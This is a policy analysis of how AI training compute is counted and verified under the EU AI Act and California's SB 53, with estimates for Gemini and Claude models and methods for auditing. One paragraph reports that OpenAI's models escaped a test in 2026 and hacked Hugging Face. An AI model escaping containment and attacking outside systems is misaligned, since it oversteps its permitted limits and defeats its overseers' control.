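Two counts that differ by more than 30% can still both be acceptable if the true total lies between them. Counts of 9 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25 differ by a factor of 1.4, but both are within the margin if the true total is 1.05 × 10^25. The largest possible ratio between two acceptable estimates is:

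1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

If the counts differ by a factor of two, at least one of them must be outside the margin.

Those gaps come from published figures. A developer has its own records, so it should be able to get much smaller gaps. If its two counts differ by more than 30%, the most likely explanation is a mistake, such as counting recomputation or leaving out a training phase.

### What the provider must document

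*Annex XI* to the AI Act lists the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. For the compute count, the relevant items are:

- the computational resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations
- the training time and other relevant details of the training
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the number of data points, such as tokens
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
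- the known or estimated energy consumption

Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should also document its estimation method, assumptions and uncertainties. A provider that assumed 40% utilization should therefore record where that figure came from and how wrong it could be.

The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* sets the rounding. The AI Office gets more precise figures than national authorities, and both get them only on request:

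| Entry | For the AI Office | For national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Length of training | Days, to at least one significant figure | One of four ranges |
| Chip-days for each type of chip | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
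| Energy used | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures |

Rounding to two significant figures changes a total by at most 5%, well within the margin. But it can hide whether a model is above the threshold. The presumption applies only above 10^25, and 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, so a provider should compare the unrounded figure with the threshold.

Rounding chip-days to one significant figure loses more precision, because an entry of 4 million could mean anything from 3.5 million to 4.5 million. For the 40,000-chip run, with a reported total of 1.4 × 10^26 operations, an official could only work out that utilization was between 36% and 46%. That is precise enough to catch a large error but not to confirm a total to within 10%.

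The form's unit for the AI Office's figure is "computational operations", but its example is in floating-point operations. A provider that trains in INT8 and follows the first wording would include integer arithmetic, which the Act's definition of a floating-point operation may leave out. The form can't change the law, but it is some evidence that its drafters expected a total of all operations.

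Providers may enter "N/A" for energy if they lack critical information from a compute or hardware provider. A company that trains on its own chips in its own data centers could hardly claim that it lacks such information. If it hadn't measured its energy use, it could still estimate it from the compute total, but that estimate couldn't be used to check the total.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the documentation duties. Meta isn't on the list. The code is voluntary, but Annex XI and the duty to notify apply to providers whether or not they sign.

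### Planned runs in the United States

California's SB 53 also applies before a run is complete, but only once training has started. The National Law Review summarizes the law's definition of a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so intending to use more than 10^26 operations isn't enough by itself. In the 40,000-chip example, the law covers the developer from the first day of training, about 72 days before the count passes 10^26.

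Intentions can change during a run. Suppose the developer had planned to stop after 60 days, at 8.3 × 10^25 operations. The law wouldn't cover the developer at first. If the developer decided on day 50 to continue to day 100, it would then intend to exceed the threshold, so the law would seem to apply from that day, about three weeks before the count reached 10^26. The best evidence of when the plan changed would be the developer's own budgets and chip schedules.

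SB 53 sets no margin of error or counting method, and developers don't have to tell the state their totals. A developer that forecasts 9.5 × 10^25 operations can reasonably say that it doesn't intend to exceed the 10^26 threshold. But if the run actually takes 1.02 × 10^26, the developer has exceeded the threshold whatever it intended, and the law has no exception for an honest estimate that was 7% too low. A developer this close to the threshold would be safest treating its model as covered, since for most developers publishing a transparency report is cheaper than risking a penalty of up to $1 million.

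While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 applied earlier in a project than SB 53 does. Its reporting duty covered planned training runs, so a company could have had to report before using any chips.

California may still make its definitions more precise through the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. According to the state's list of required reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the recommendations must cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the department could address intended runs as well as the threshold itself. It must take account of widely accepted national and international standards. Without such a standard for counting training compute, the EU's guidelines are the most obvious official model for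 a counting method or a margin of error.

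## How far outside estimates can be trusted

SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training compute totals, and in the EU providers report theirs to the Commission, not to the public. To judge whether a model exceeds a threshold, outsiders have to estimate its compute from benchmark scores, prices, news reports about chips and occasional remarks by executives. If the model was trained on in-house chips, there is no outside cloud provider that might confirm the estimate.

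### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, is a useful case because outsiders had more information than usual. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, identifies the chip as TPU v4 and describes pods of 4,096 chips in several data centers, but gives the number of chips only as "a large fleet". The news site The Information reported that Google had gathered 77,000 TPU v4 chips for the Gemini project, while SemiAnalysis suggested 14 pods, or 57,344 chips.

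At TPU v4's peak speed and 40% utilization, a 30-day month gives:

77,000 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 2.2 × 10^25

57,344 × 2.592 × 10^6 × 2.75 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^25

Neither number is much use without the length of the run, which Google didn't publish. Outsiders considered anything from one to six months:

| Length of run | 57,344 chips | 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
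| 3 months | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| 4 months | 6.5 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 months | 9.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

The highest total is eight times the lowest. The unknown duration accounts for a factor of six, and the disagreement about chips for a factor of 1.3. Varying the assumed utilization widens the range further. At 30%, the rate that fit PaLM, the lowest total falls to 1.2 × 10^25, and at 60% the highest rises to 2.0 × 10^26.

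The chip counts are also less reliable than they seem. The 77,000 chips were for the whole Gemini project, which included smaller models and presumably many experiments, so some may never have been used to train Ultra. Google also kept a small part of each pod in reserve for failures and maintenance, so counting whole pods slightly overstates the number in use.

Epoch AI combined hardware reports like these with an estimate from benchmark scores and arrived at 5.0 × 10^25. The hardware part alone came to about 6 × 10^25, assuming 40–60% utilization. The text of the notebook behind it gives a duration of three to six months, but the code uses one to six. With three to six months in the code, the hardware estimate rises to about 10^26, which was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 at the time.

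The published figure seems to have come down over time. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Epoch AI's estimate as 9 × 10^25 in February 2024. SemiAnalysis placed the model at about 7 × 10^25 in a chart that June. These estimates are within a factor of two, but they share most of their sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Google did publish one more clue. It chose the number of training tokens for its largest models by a method from a 2022 DeepMind paper, which for a dense model works out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If Ultra was dense, the architecture formula becomes:

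C ≈ 6 × P × 20P = 120P²

A total of 5 × 10^25 operations would then mean about 645 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. Someone who knew the parameter count could estimate the compute without knowing which chips were used. But the estimate scales with the square of the parameter count, so a rumored count that was wrong by a factor of two would make the compute estimate wrong by a factor of four.

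### What Google has disclosed since

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 doesn't allow a useful count either, because it leaves out the number of TPU v5p pods and the length of the run. One pod of 8,960 chips at 40% utilization performs about 4.3 × 10^24 operations a month. Two pods for two months would give 1.7 × 10^25, and ten pods for four months would give 1.7 × 10^26, so the total could be on either side of California's threshold. Google doesn't appear to have published a chip count, run length or compute total for any later Gemini model.

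Some forecasters estimate training compute from the chips Google owns. When Google released Gemini 2.0, it also announced clusters of 100,000 Trillium chips. One full cluster could perform 2.9 × 10^26 BF16 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. An online forecaster assumed that Google had used two or three of these clusters and estimated that training Gemini 2.0 took 6–9 × 10^26 operations. That may be right, but owning the chips doesn't mean that Google used them all for one model.

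Chip supply used to set a meaningful upper limit on the compute a training run could have used. In 2023, 77,000 TPU v4 chips would have needed about four and a half months to perform 10^26 operations, so a shorter run on them couldn't have reached that total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts TPU shipments by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, at about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Some of them go to other companies, but Google plainly has enough to cross any current threshold many times over, so outsiders can no longer use supply to rule out that a run crossed one.

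### Epoch AI's estimates and their labels

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and stops in mid-2025. Each has a confidence label:

| Model | Estimate | Label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Hardware reports and benchmark scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No figure | Speculative | Performance and Google's resources |
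| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Speculative | Performance and Google's resources |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision | Anthropic's remarks about cost |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision | Training time, chips and xAI's statements |

Epoch AI's methods page, *Estimation*, gives 90% ranges for a similar set of labels. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. These names differ slightly from those in the list, but they seem to describe the same three levels. If so, the range for Claude Opus 4 is 4.8 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^27, which extends from below the EU threshold to far above California's. Epoch AI's note on the model gives a much narrower range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but California's threshold is still in the middle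 of it.

Even an estimate with the best label could be off by a factor of three, so it has to be above 3 × 10^26 before an outsider can be fairly sure that the model exceeds 10^26. Grok-3 is the only model in the table with an estimate that high.

When there is no hardware information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a new model's score would normally take. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by applying it to models with known compute, with those figures hidden. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In two of the seven published comparisons, the method put a model above the EU threshold when its actual compute was below it. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the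 method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

Such errors should grow over time, and they should mostly be overestimates. Better algorithms let a newer model reach the same score with less training compute, so a curve fitted to older models gives too high a figure for newer ones. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not estimating Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from benchmarks. It also didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores depend partly on how much reasoning they generate for each answer.

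An outsider also cannot assume that each generation takes more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

Some published claims are much further off than these estimates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after the governor signed SB 53, states that no current model meets the law's threshold of 10^26 operations and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. But Meta had published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to put its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than a factor of three below the threshold. Epoch AI had already identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, and projected about 30 such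 models by the start of 2027.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also published Anthropic's pretraining losses. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's pretraining losses and proposed using them to set limits on AI development.

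Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, made the same points on X that day. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside but thought the issue was too important to keep the information secret.

Estimating a Claude model's training compute is a good test of outside estimates for in-house chips, since Anthropic trains partly on TPUs and Trainium. Outsiders have to guess which chips Anthropic used as well as how many.

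Kaplan attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says have driven most of the recent gains in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a longer Chinese account, reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research. Compute would still matter a great deal, because the developer would need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

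Some of Kaplan's other data show why performance is a poor guide to training compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. An outsider who assumed that the stronger model had the larger pretraining run would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

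As under SB 53, the totals include post-training. McCandlish confirmed this on X, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

The disclosure is still hard to use for more exact estimates. Anthropic gave no total for any model, didn't list models below 10^26 operations and didn't describe its counting method. It may not have counted the compute used to generate private synthetic data or to train any older weights it reused, so a Claude model's legal total could be higher than Anthropic's figure.

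"Most" also allows the largest models to be exceptions. Anthropic's 2026 releases included small models such as Haiku 5.5 and large ones such as Fable 5.2, and each counts as one model regardless of size. The forecaster Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement could still be true if Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, took more than 10^26 operations to train.

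For the same reason, nobody can calculate how wrong the public estimates were. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4 may well be too high, but the statement about 2026 releases doesn't cover that model, which came out in 2025. An older forecast, based on Amazon's Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic, was more clearly wrong. It treated the cluster as equivalent to 250,000 H100s and predicted that new models in the second half of 2025 would take between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Most of the Claude models released a year later took less than a fifth of the lower figure. The cluster may have been as large as the forecast assumed, but Anthropic evidently didn't use its full capacity for months on each model.

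### How one forecaster revised an estimate

Nesov had previously guessed that Anthropic pre-trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. After the disclosure, Nesov tried out a total about four times lower and worked out which assumptions would have to change:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
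| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |

The architecture formula reproduces both totals:

6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) = 3.0 × 10^26

6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) = 7.3 × 10^25

Halving the tokens per parameter halves the total. Using the smaller model halves it again, because in this calculation fewer parameters also mean fewer tokens.

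The hardware's total output also falls to a quarter, because there are half as many chips and each runs at half the speed in BF16 that it would in FP8. At 40% utilization, both versions of the run therefore take about three months. Nesov had assumed FP8 because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to be 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while older chips were only twice as fast in FP8. That seemed to show that the industry was moving toward FP8, but it was indirect evidence about what Anthropic had done on other chips.

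The last row of the table concerns serving because Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins. A model with fewer active parameters should be cheaper to run, so to match those margins with a smaller model, Nesov had to assume that Anthropic's chips work less efficiently when serving users. Halving the parameters would have required a utilization of about 30%, so Nesov settled on a smaller cut and a utilization of about 40%.

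The revised estimate is internally consistent, but Nesov chose its inputs to match Anthropic's statement, so the consistency doesn't confirm any of them. Other inputs would also match. For example, a model with the original 650 billion active parameters would take the same 7.3 × 10^25 operations if Anthropic had trained it on about 29 tokens per parameter. Nesov also had to infer that the Opus 4 models released in 2026 were among those below 10^26 operations, since Anthropic didn't name the models.

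The original assumptions were all reasonable, and none was off by much more than a factor of two, but together they put the outside estimate on what now looks like the wrong side of California's threshold.

### Leading models outside SB 53

If a developer's best model took 7.3 × 10^25 operations to train, it isn't a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is, so the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. If the developer has never started training a model above the law's compute threshold, it isn't a frontier developer either, and the rest of the law doesn't apply to it.

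Anthropic is probably still covered. The statement that most of its models were below the threshold suggests that at least one was above it, and one is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the public can't tell which Claude models the law covers, and knows less about other companies. If an estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 could be off by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.4 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26.

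Before the disclosure, outsiders could reasonably assume that any model among the best in the world had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. That assumption let journalists and researchers treat SB 53 as a law about leading models without knowing any developer's training totals. It no longer holds for at least some of Anthropic's models, and better algorithms will probably weaken it further.

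In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI afterwards asked for a stricter law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold, IT之家 reports. That may be right, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so the claim must depend on someone else's information about OpenAI's models. The law's definition of a reportable incident could also have excluded the hack.

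California may come to rely less on counting training compute. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a report that recommends baseline safety standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing during training. Until the Legislature acts on these recommendations, the duties in SB 53 still depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations.

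### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the law's 10^26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. Anthropic can't confirm this without its competitors' data.

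David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. He argued that such a low threshold would cover developers of much less capable systems, and that large companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

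The figure of 10^27 looks too high for leading models in general. If some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. The figure might be right for the very largest models. One comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* said Anthropic's Mythos was plausibly big enough to make full use of 10^27 operations, assuming about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. At 60 tokens per parameter, the ratio Nesov now prefers for Opus, Mythos would take about 5 × 10^26. Nesov's latest guesses are around 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a model that Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027.

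Sacks has a stronger point about less capable systems. Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^25 threshold would cover models that the leading ones surpassed long ago. Its list of models above 10^25 includes several from smaller companies, such as Mistral and Inflection. By the cost estimates given earlier, a run of that size costs roughly $7–14 million in computing, which a well-funded startup can afford.

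The objection about small companies depends on what "large developer" means. SB 53 defines one by $500 million in yearly revenue, and a 10^25 threshold with the same condition would exempt most startups. The EU threshold has no revenue condition. If Anthropic defines "large" as SB 53 does, Sacks's argument applies better to the EU law than to Anthropic's proposal.

A lower threshold, such as 10^25, would also make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a leading model is covered. Every total in the table for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is above 10^25, though they differ by a factor of eight, and Nesov's estimate for Opus stayed above 10^25 even after falling by three quarters. The uncertain cases would be smaller models and those from less wealthy developers. Epoch AI found 22 models in 2025 that it believed were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out.

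## Who holds the records and what a regulator can check

Outsiders learned that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train only because Anthropic said so. The developer alone holds some inputs to the count, whichever chips it uses. Whether anyone else holds the other inputs depends on who owns the chips.

### The inputs one by one

| Input | Who knows it if the developer rents Nvidia chips | Who knows it if the developer runs its own chips |
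|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Developer and cloud company | Developer |
| Hours | Developer and cloud company | Developer |
| Peak throughput | Nvidia and its customers | Developer, and customers if it also rents the chips out |
| Number format | Developer | Developer |
| Utilization | Developer, with partial evidence at the cloud company | Developer |
| Active parameters | Developer | Developer |
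| Training tokens | Developer | Developer |

Besides billing records, a cloud company keeps data on how well its machines are working. Erben and colleagues say a regulator could use such records to spot large training runs. A customer that had tens of thousands of closely connected chips for a certain length of time was probably training a large model.

These records give only an upper limit on the size of the run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. If three of them each supply 4 × 10^25 operations for one model, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold, but each company sees less than half the threshold amount.

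Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such checks may be worth less when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm. But with or without in-house chips, only the developer knows the number format, the active parameter count and the token count, though anyone can count the parameters of a model with published weights. So the architecture-based count depends on the developer's word in both cases, and in-house chips mainly weaken the outside check on the hardware-based count.

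Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing capacity each developer has give a rough idea of how much this matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures capacity in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak 8-bit speed relative to an Nvidia H100. OpenAI rents its chips, so Epoch AI could estimate its capacity both from the electric power it disclosed and from its reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100-equivalents. (For the end of 2024 they agreed less well, at 384,000 and 506,000.)

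Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, pays no cloud bill to another company. The closest equivalent is a line for shared costs in Alphabet's accounts. It came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and covers AI research, but also some legal, personnel and charitable spending. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind is 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for OpenAI.

### What suppliers, customers and observers know

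Google's suppliers keep their own records. Broadcom helps design TPUs and ships them to Google, so it knows how many it has delivered. TSMC, which manufactures the chips, knows how many wafers it processed. Outsiders can also estimate TPU shipments. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were faster.

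Neither supplier knows what happens to the chips afterwards. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September 2026 that the company wondered whether customers would deploy its chips "on a timely basis" (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Epoch AI estimates that 69% (range 55% to 88%) of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running. Delivery records alone would therefore overstate the number of chips available for training.

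Companies that rent or buy TPUs know how fast the chips run, so they could expose a false figure for peak speed. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra, Quilici and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle among the current customers. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, has run its own tests of Ironwood serving an open model. Customers could also report the utilization they reach, but Google's engineers may do better or worse on a Gemini model.

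When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, Google is the outside company that holds the records. Anthropic also has to describe its computing costs to investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion and that most of it went to research and development. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the chip's BF16 peak, $8.9 billion would buy about 6.4 × 10^27 operations, or 64 times California's threshold. The bill is good evidence of Anthropic's total spending, but it covers many models and experiments, so it is weak evidence of the compute used for any one of them.

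Satellite images and planning records can show where a data center is and roughly how large it is, even if it uses in-house chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, had 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center. But the owner of a building may not be the one using its chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location may not show who uses it either, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

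Developers' publications don't supply the missing information. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a review of open-weight models, reports limited data on which hardware developers used to train each model, for both open and closed models.

### Google's fleet as an upper limit

Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The group's later documentation estimates how much of this DeepMind used:

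| Quantity, end of 2025 | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity Google owned, in H100-equivalents | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Capacity up and running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million |
| DeepMind's share of running capacity | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's capacity | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |

DeepMind's share is the weakest part of the estimate. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served Google Cloud in 2025. Epoch AI then assumed that DeepMind accounted for about 35% of the cloud half, since that half includes Gemini services for businesses, and about 57% of the rest:

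0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Epoch AI says the last two percentages involve a lot of guesswork. For 2024, when Google gave no such split, Epoch AI used a range of 25% to 75% and called this "a fairly unprincipled guess".

For a legal threshold, though, it hardly matters whether these guesses are right. In FP8 at 40% utilization, DeepMind's estimated capacity could perform:

1.58 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.25 × 10^21 operations per second

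At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take 22 hours, or between 14 and 35 hours across Epoch AI's range. As with Broadcom's shipments, a regulator can't use a figure this large to rule out that a model crossed the threshold. The capacity also includes chips used to answer users' questions.

The 40,000-chip run from earlier sections would use less than 3% of DeepMind's capacity, so a regulator with even a very good estimate of the whole fleet couldn't tell whether a run of that size took place.

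Fleet size is more useful for ruling out small developers. A company with 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would need about 19 months at 40% utilization to reach 10^26 operations. A regulator that was sure of the chip count could reasonably leave that company alone, as long as it wasn't renting others.

### Comparing the two counts

A regulator's easiest check is to ask the developer for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based count and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They chose such a large gap partly because counts made in good faith can differ by a factor of two.

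Allowing a tenfold gap between estimates seems too lenient, except when deciding whether to accuse a developer. If the 40,000-chip developer reported 1.38 × 10^26 operations from its hardware and 1.5 × 10^25 from its architecture, it would pass, although the figures are on opposite sides of California's threshold. Under the European Commission's 30% margin, two acceptable estimates can't differ by more than a factor of about 1.86. If the estimates differ by a factor of between two and ten, the regulator should at least ask for the inputs, which Erben and colleagues suggest as a further step.

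A bigger weakness is that a dishonest developer can make the two counts agree. Suppose the developer in the example reports 20,000 chips instead of 40,000 and 19.2 trillion tokens instead of 38.4 trillion:

20,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.9 × 10^25

6 × 6 × 10^11 × 1.92 × 10^13 = 6.9 × 10^25

The counts match exactly, utilization is a plausible 40%, and the total is below California's threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing counts wouldn't detect fraudulent reporting. The comparison is good at catching mistakes, such as a missing training phase or the wrong number format, and those are probably more common than fraud.

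Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating compute from benchmark scores to spot-check models reported to be well below the threshold. That wouldn't catch this developer either, because Epoch AI's benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the false total is too low by only a factor of two.

If the developer had rented the chips, the cloud company's invoice would show 40,000 of them. With in-house chips, the regulator needs another record that the developer didn't write, and electricity records are the most promising.

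### Checking the electricity

Suppose each chip in the example uses an average of 1 kW. In 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the chips use:

40,000 × 1 kW × 2,400 hours = 96 GWh

A regulator can run this calculation backwards to estimate chip use from electricity use. Dividing 96 GWh by 1 kW per chip gives 96 million chip-hours, or 4 million chip-days. A developer that claimed to have used only 20,000 chips would have to explain why those chips consumed twice as much electricity as expected.

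But a regulator can't tell from energy use alone how much useful arithmetic the chips did. The same 96 million chip-hours could produce 6.9 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilization or 2.1 × 10^26 at 60%. A chip draws less power at lower utilization, but not in proportion, so the regulator couldn't easily tell these cases apart. It would also have to know the number format, because switching from BF16 to FP8 can double the number of operations without doubling the power.

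The regulator also needs to know what the meter covers. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power from each chip's thermal design power, which is roughly the most heat its cooling has to remove. It multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and the network, then multiplies again to include cooling and other losses in the building. If those losses add 10% and the 1 kW is for the chip alone, each chip adds about 2 kW at the building's meter, and the run uses about 192 GWh. An official who divided that by 1 kW would get twice the correct number of chip-hours.

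The factor of 1.82 comes from an Nvidia server, so it may be wrong for TPUs. Epoch AI couldn't find a published thermal design power for TPU v5p. Google must know both numbers, but if an official gets them from Google, the check is no longer fully independent.

The electricity company's bill is independent of the developer, but it covers a whole site. On a campus drawing 400 MW, the run in the example would be about a fifth of the load, and a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own records to work out the run's share of the bill. The regulator can still use the bill to check those records, because the energy recorded for all the jobs has to add up to the metered total. A developer that recorded only half of one run's energy would have to assign the other half to something else.

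Finer measurements might reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a monitor that compares the electric current going into a GPU with a reference for the workload the operator declared. A regulator would probably need the developer's help to record the reference for an in-house chip, so it matters how well the monitor works when the reference is incomplete or corrupt, which the paper also tests.

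### Audited logs of every job

An auditor could instead check the developer's records from the inside. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on every chip they use. For each job, the log would include:

- the type of chip and the number of chip-hours
- the time and the person or account responsible
- the code, datasets or number of tokens
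- for work done for users, whether the results later go into training

The company would convert the chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would then verify the totals. They are meant to show whether a company is slowing down its work on more capable AI, not whether a model exceeds a threshold. But the same log would also show which jobs belonged to a model and how many chip-hours they took, which are two of the hardest things to establish about a training run on a shared fleet.

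Converting different chips into one unit loses information that a compute count needs. The conversion ratio can depend on the number format. A TPU v5p counts as about 0.46 of an H100 by peak BF16 or INT8 throughput, but only 0.23 by peak FP8 throughput. If the log used 0.46 for an FP8 job, an official who converted the result into operations would double the count. Utilization also differs between chips. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios, which would let an official undo the conversion. But keeping the original chip-hours for each type of chip is safer for a legal count.

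Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing scheme. They think additional measures would let an auditor limit the error to about 6% even against such a company. This figure covers the whole scheme, not just the conversion between chips.

An error of 6% may not be comparable to the European Commission's 30% margin. The proposed disclosures describe shares of a company's total compute, and if the 6% is also a share of that total, it could hide an entire large run. At its estimated capacity, DeepMind could perform about 4.9 × 10^27 BF16 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, and 6% of that is 2.9 × 10^26, nearly three times California's threshold. An audit accurate enough to confirm a company-wide slowdown might therefore miss a model that SB 53 should cover. To check a threshold, an auditor would have to trace the jobs for each model, starting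 with the finished weights and working back through the checkpoints.

A company could hide training by reporting the chips it used as idle. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, 7% of compute is idle, including spare chips and new ones not yet in use. The electricity bill could help a regulator check such a claim, because chips that are switched off use little power.

The proposal is new, and Larsen and Dean (2026) say on their blog that they published it quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) makes the broader case for such audits, ideally with government support, and has medium confidence in it.

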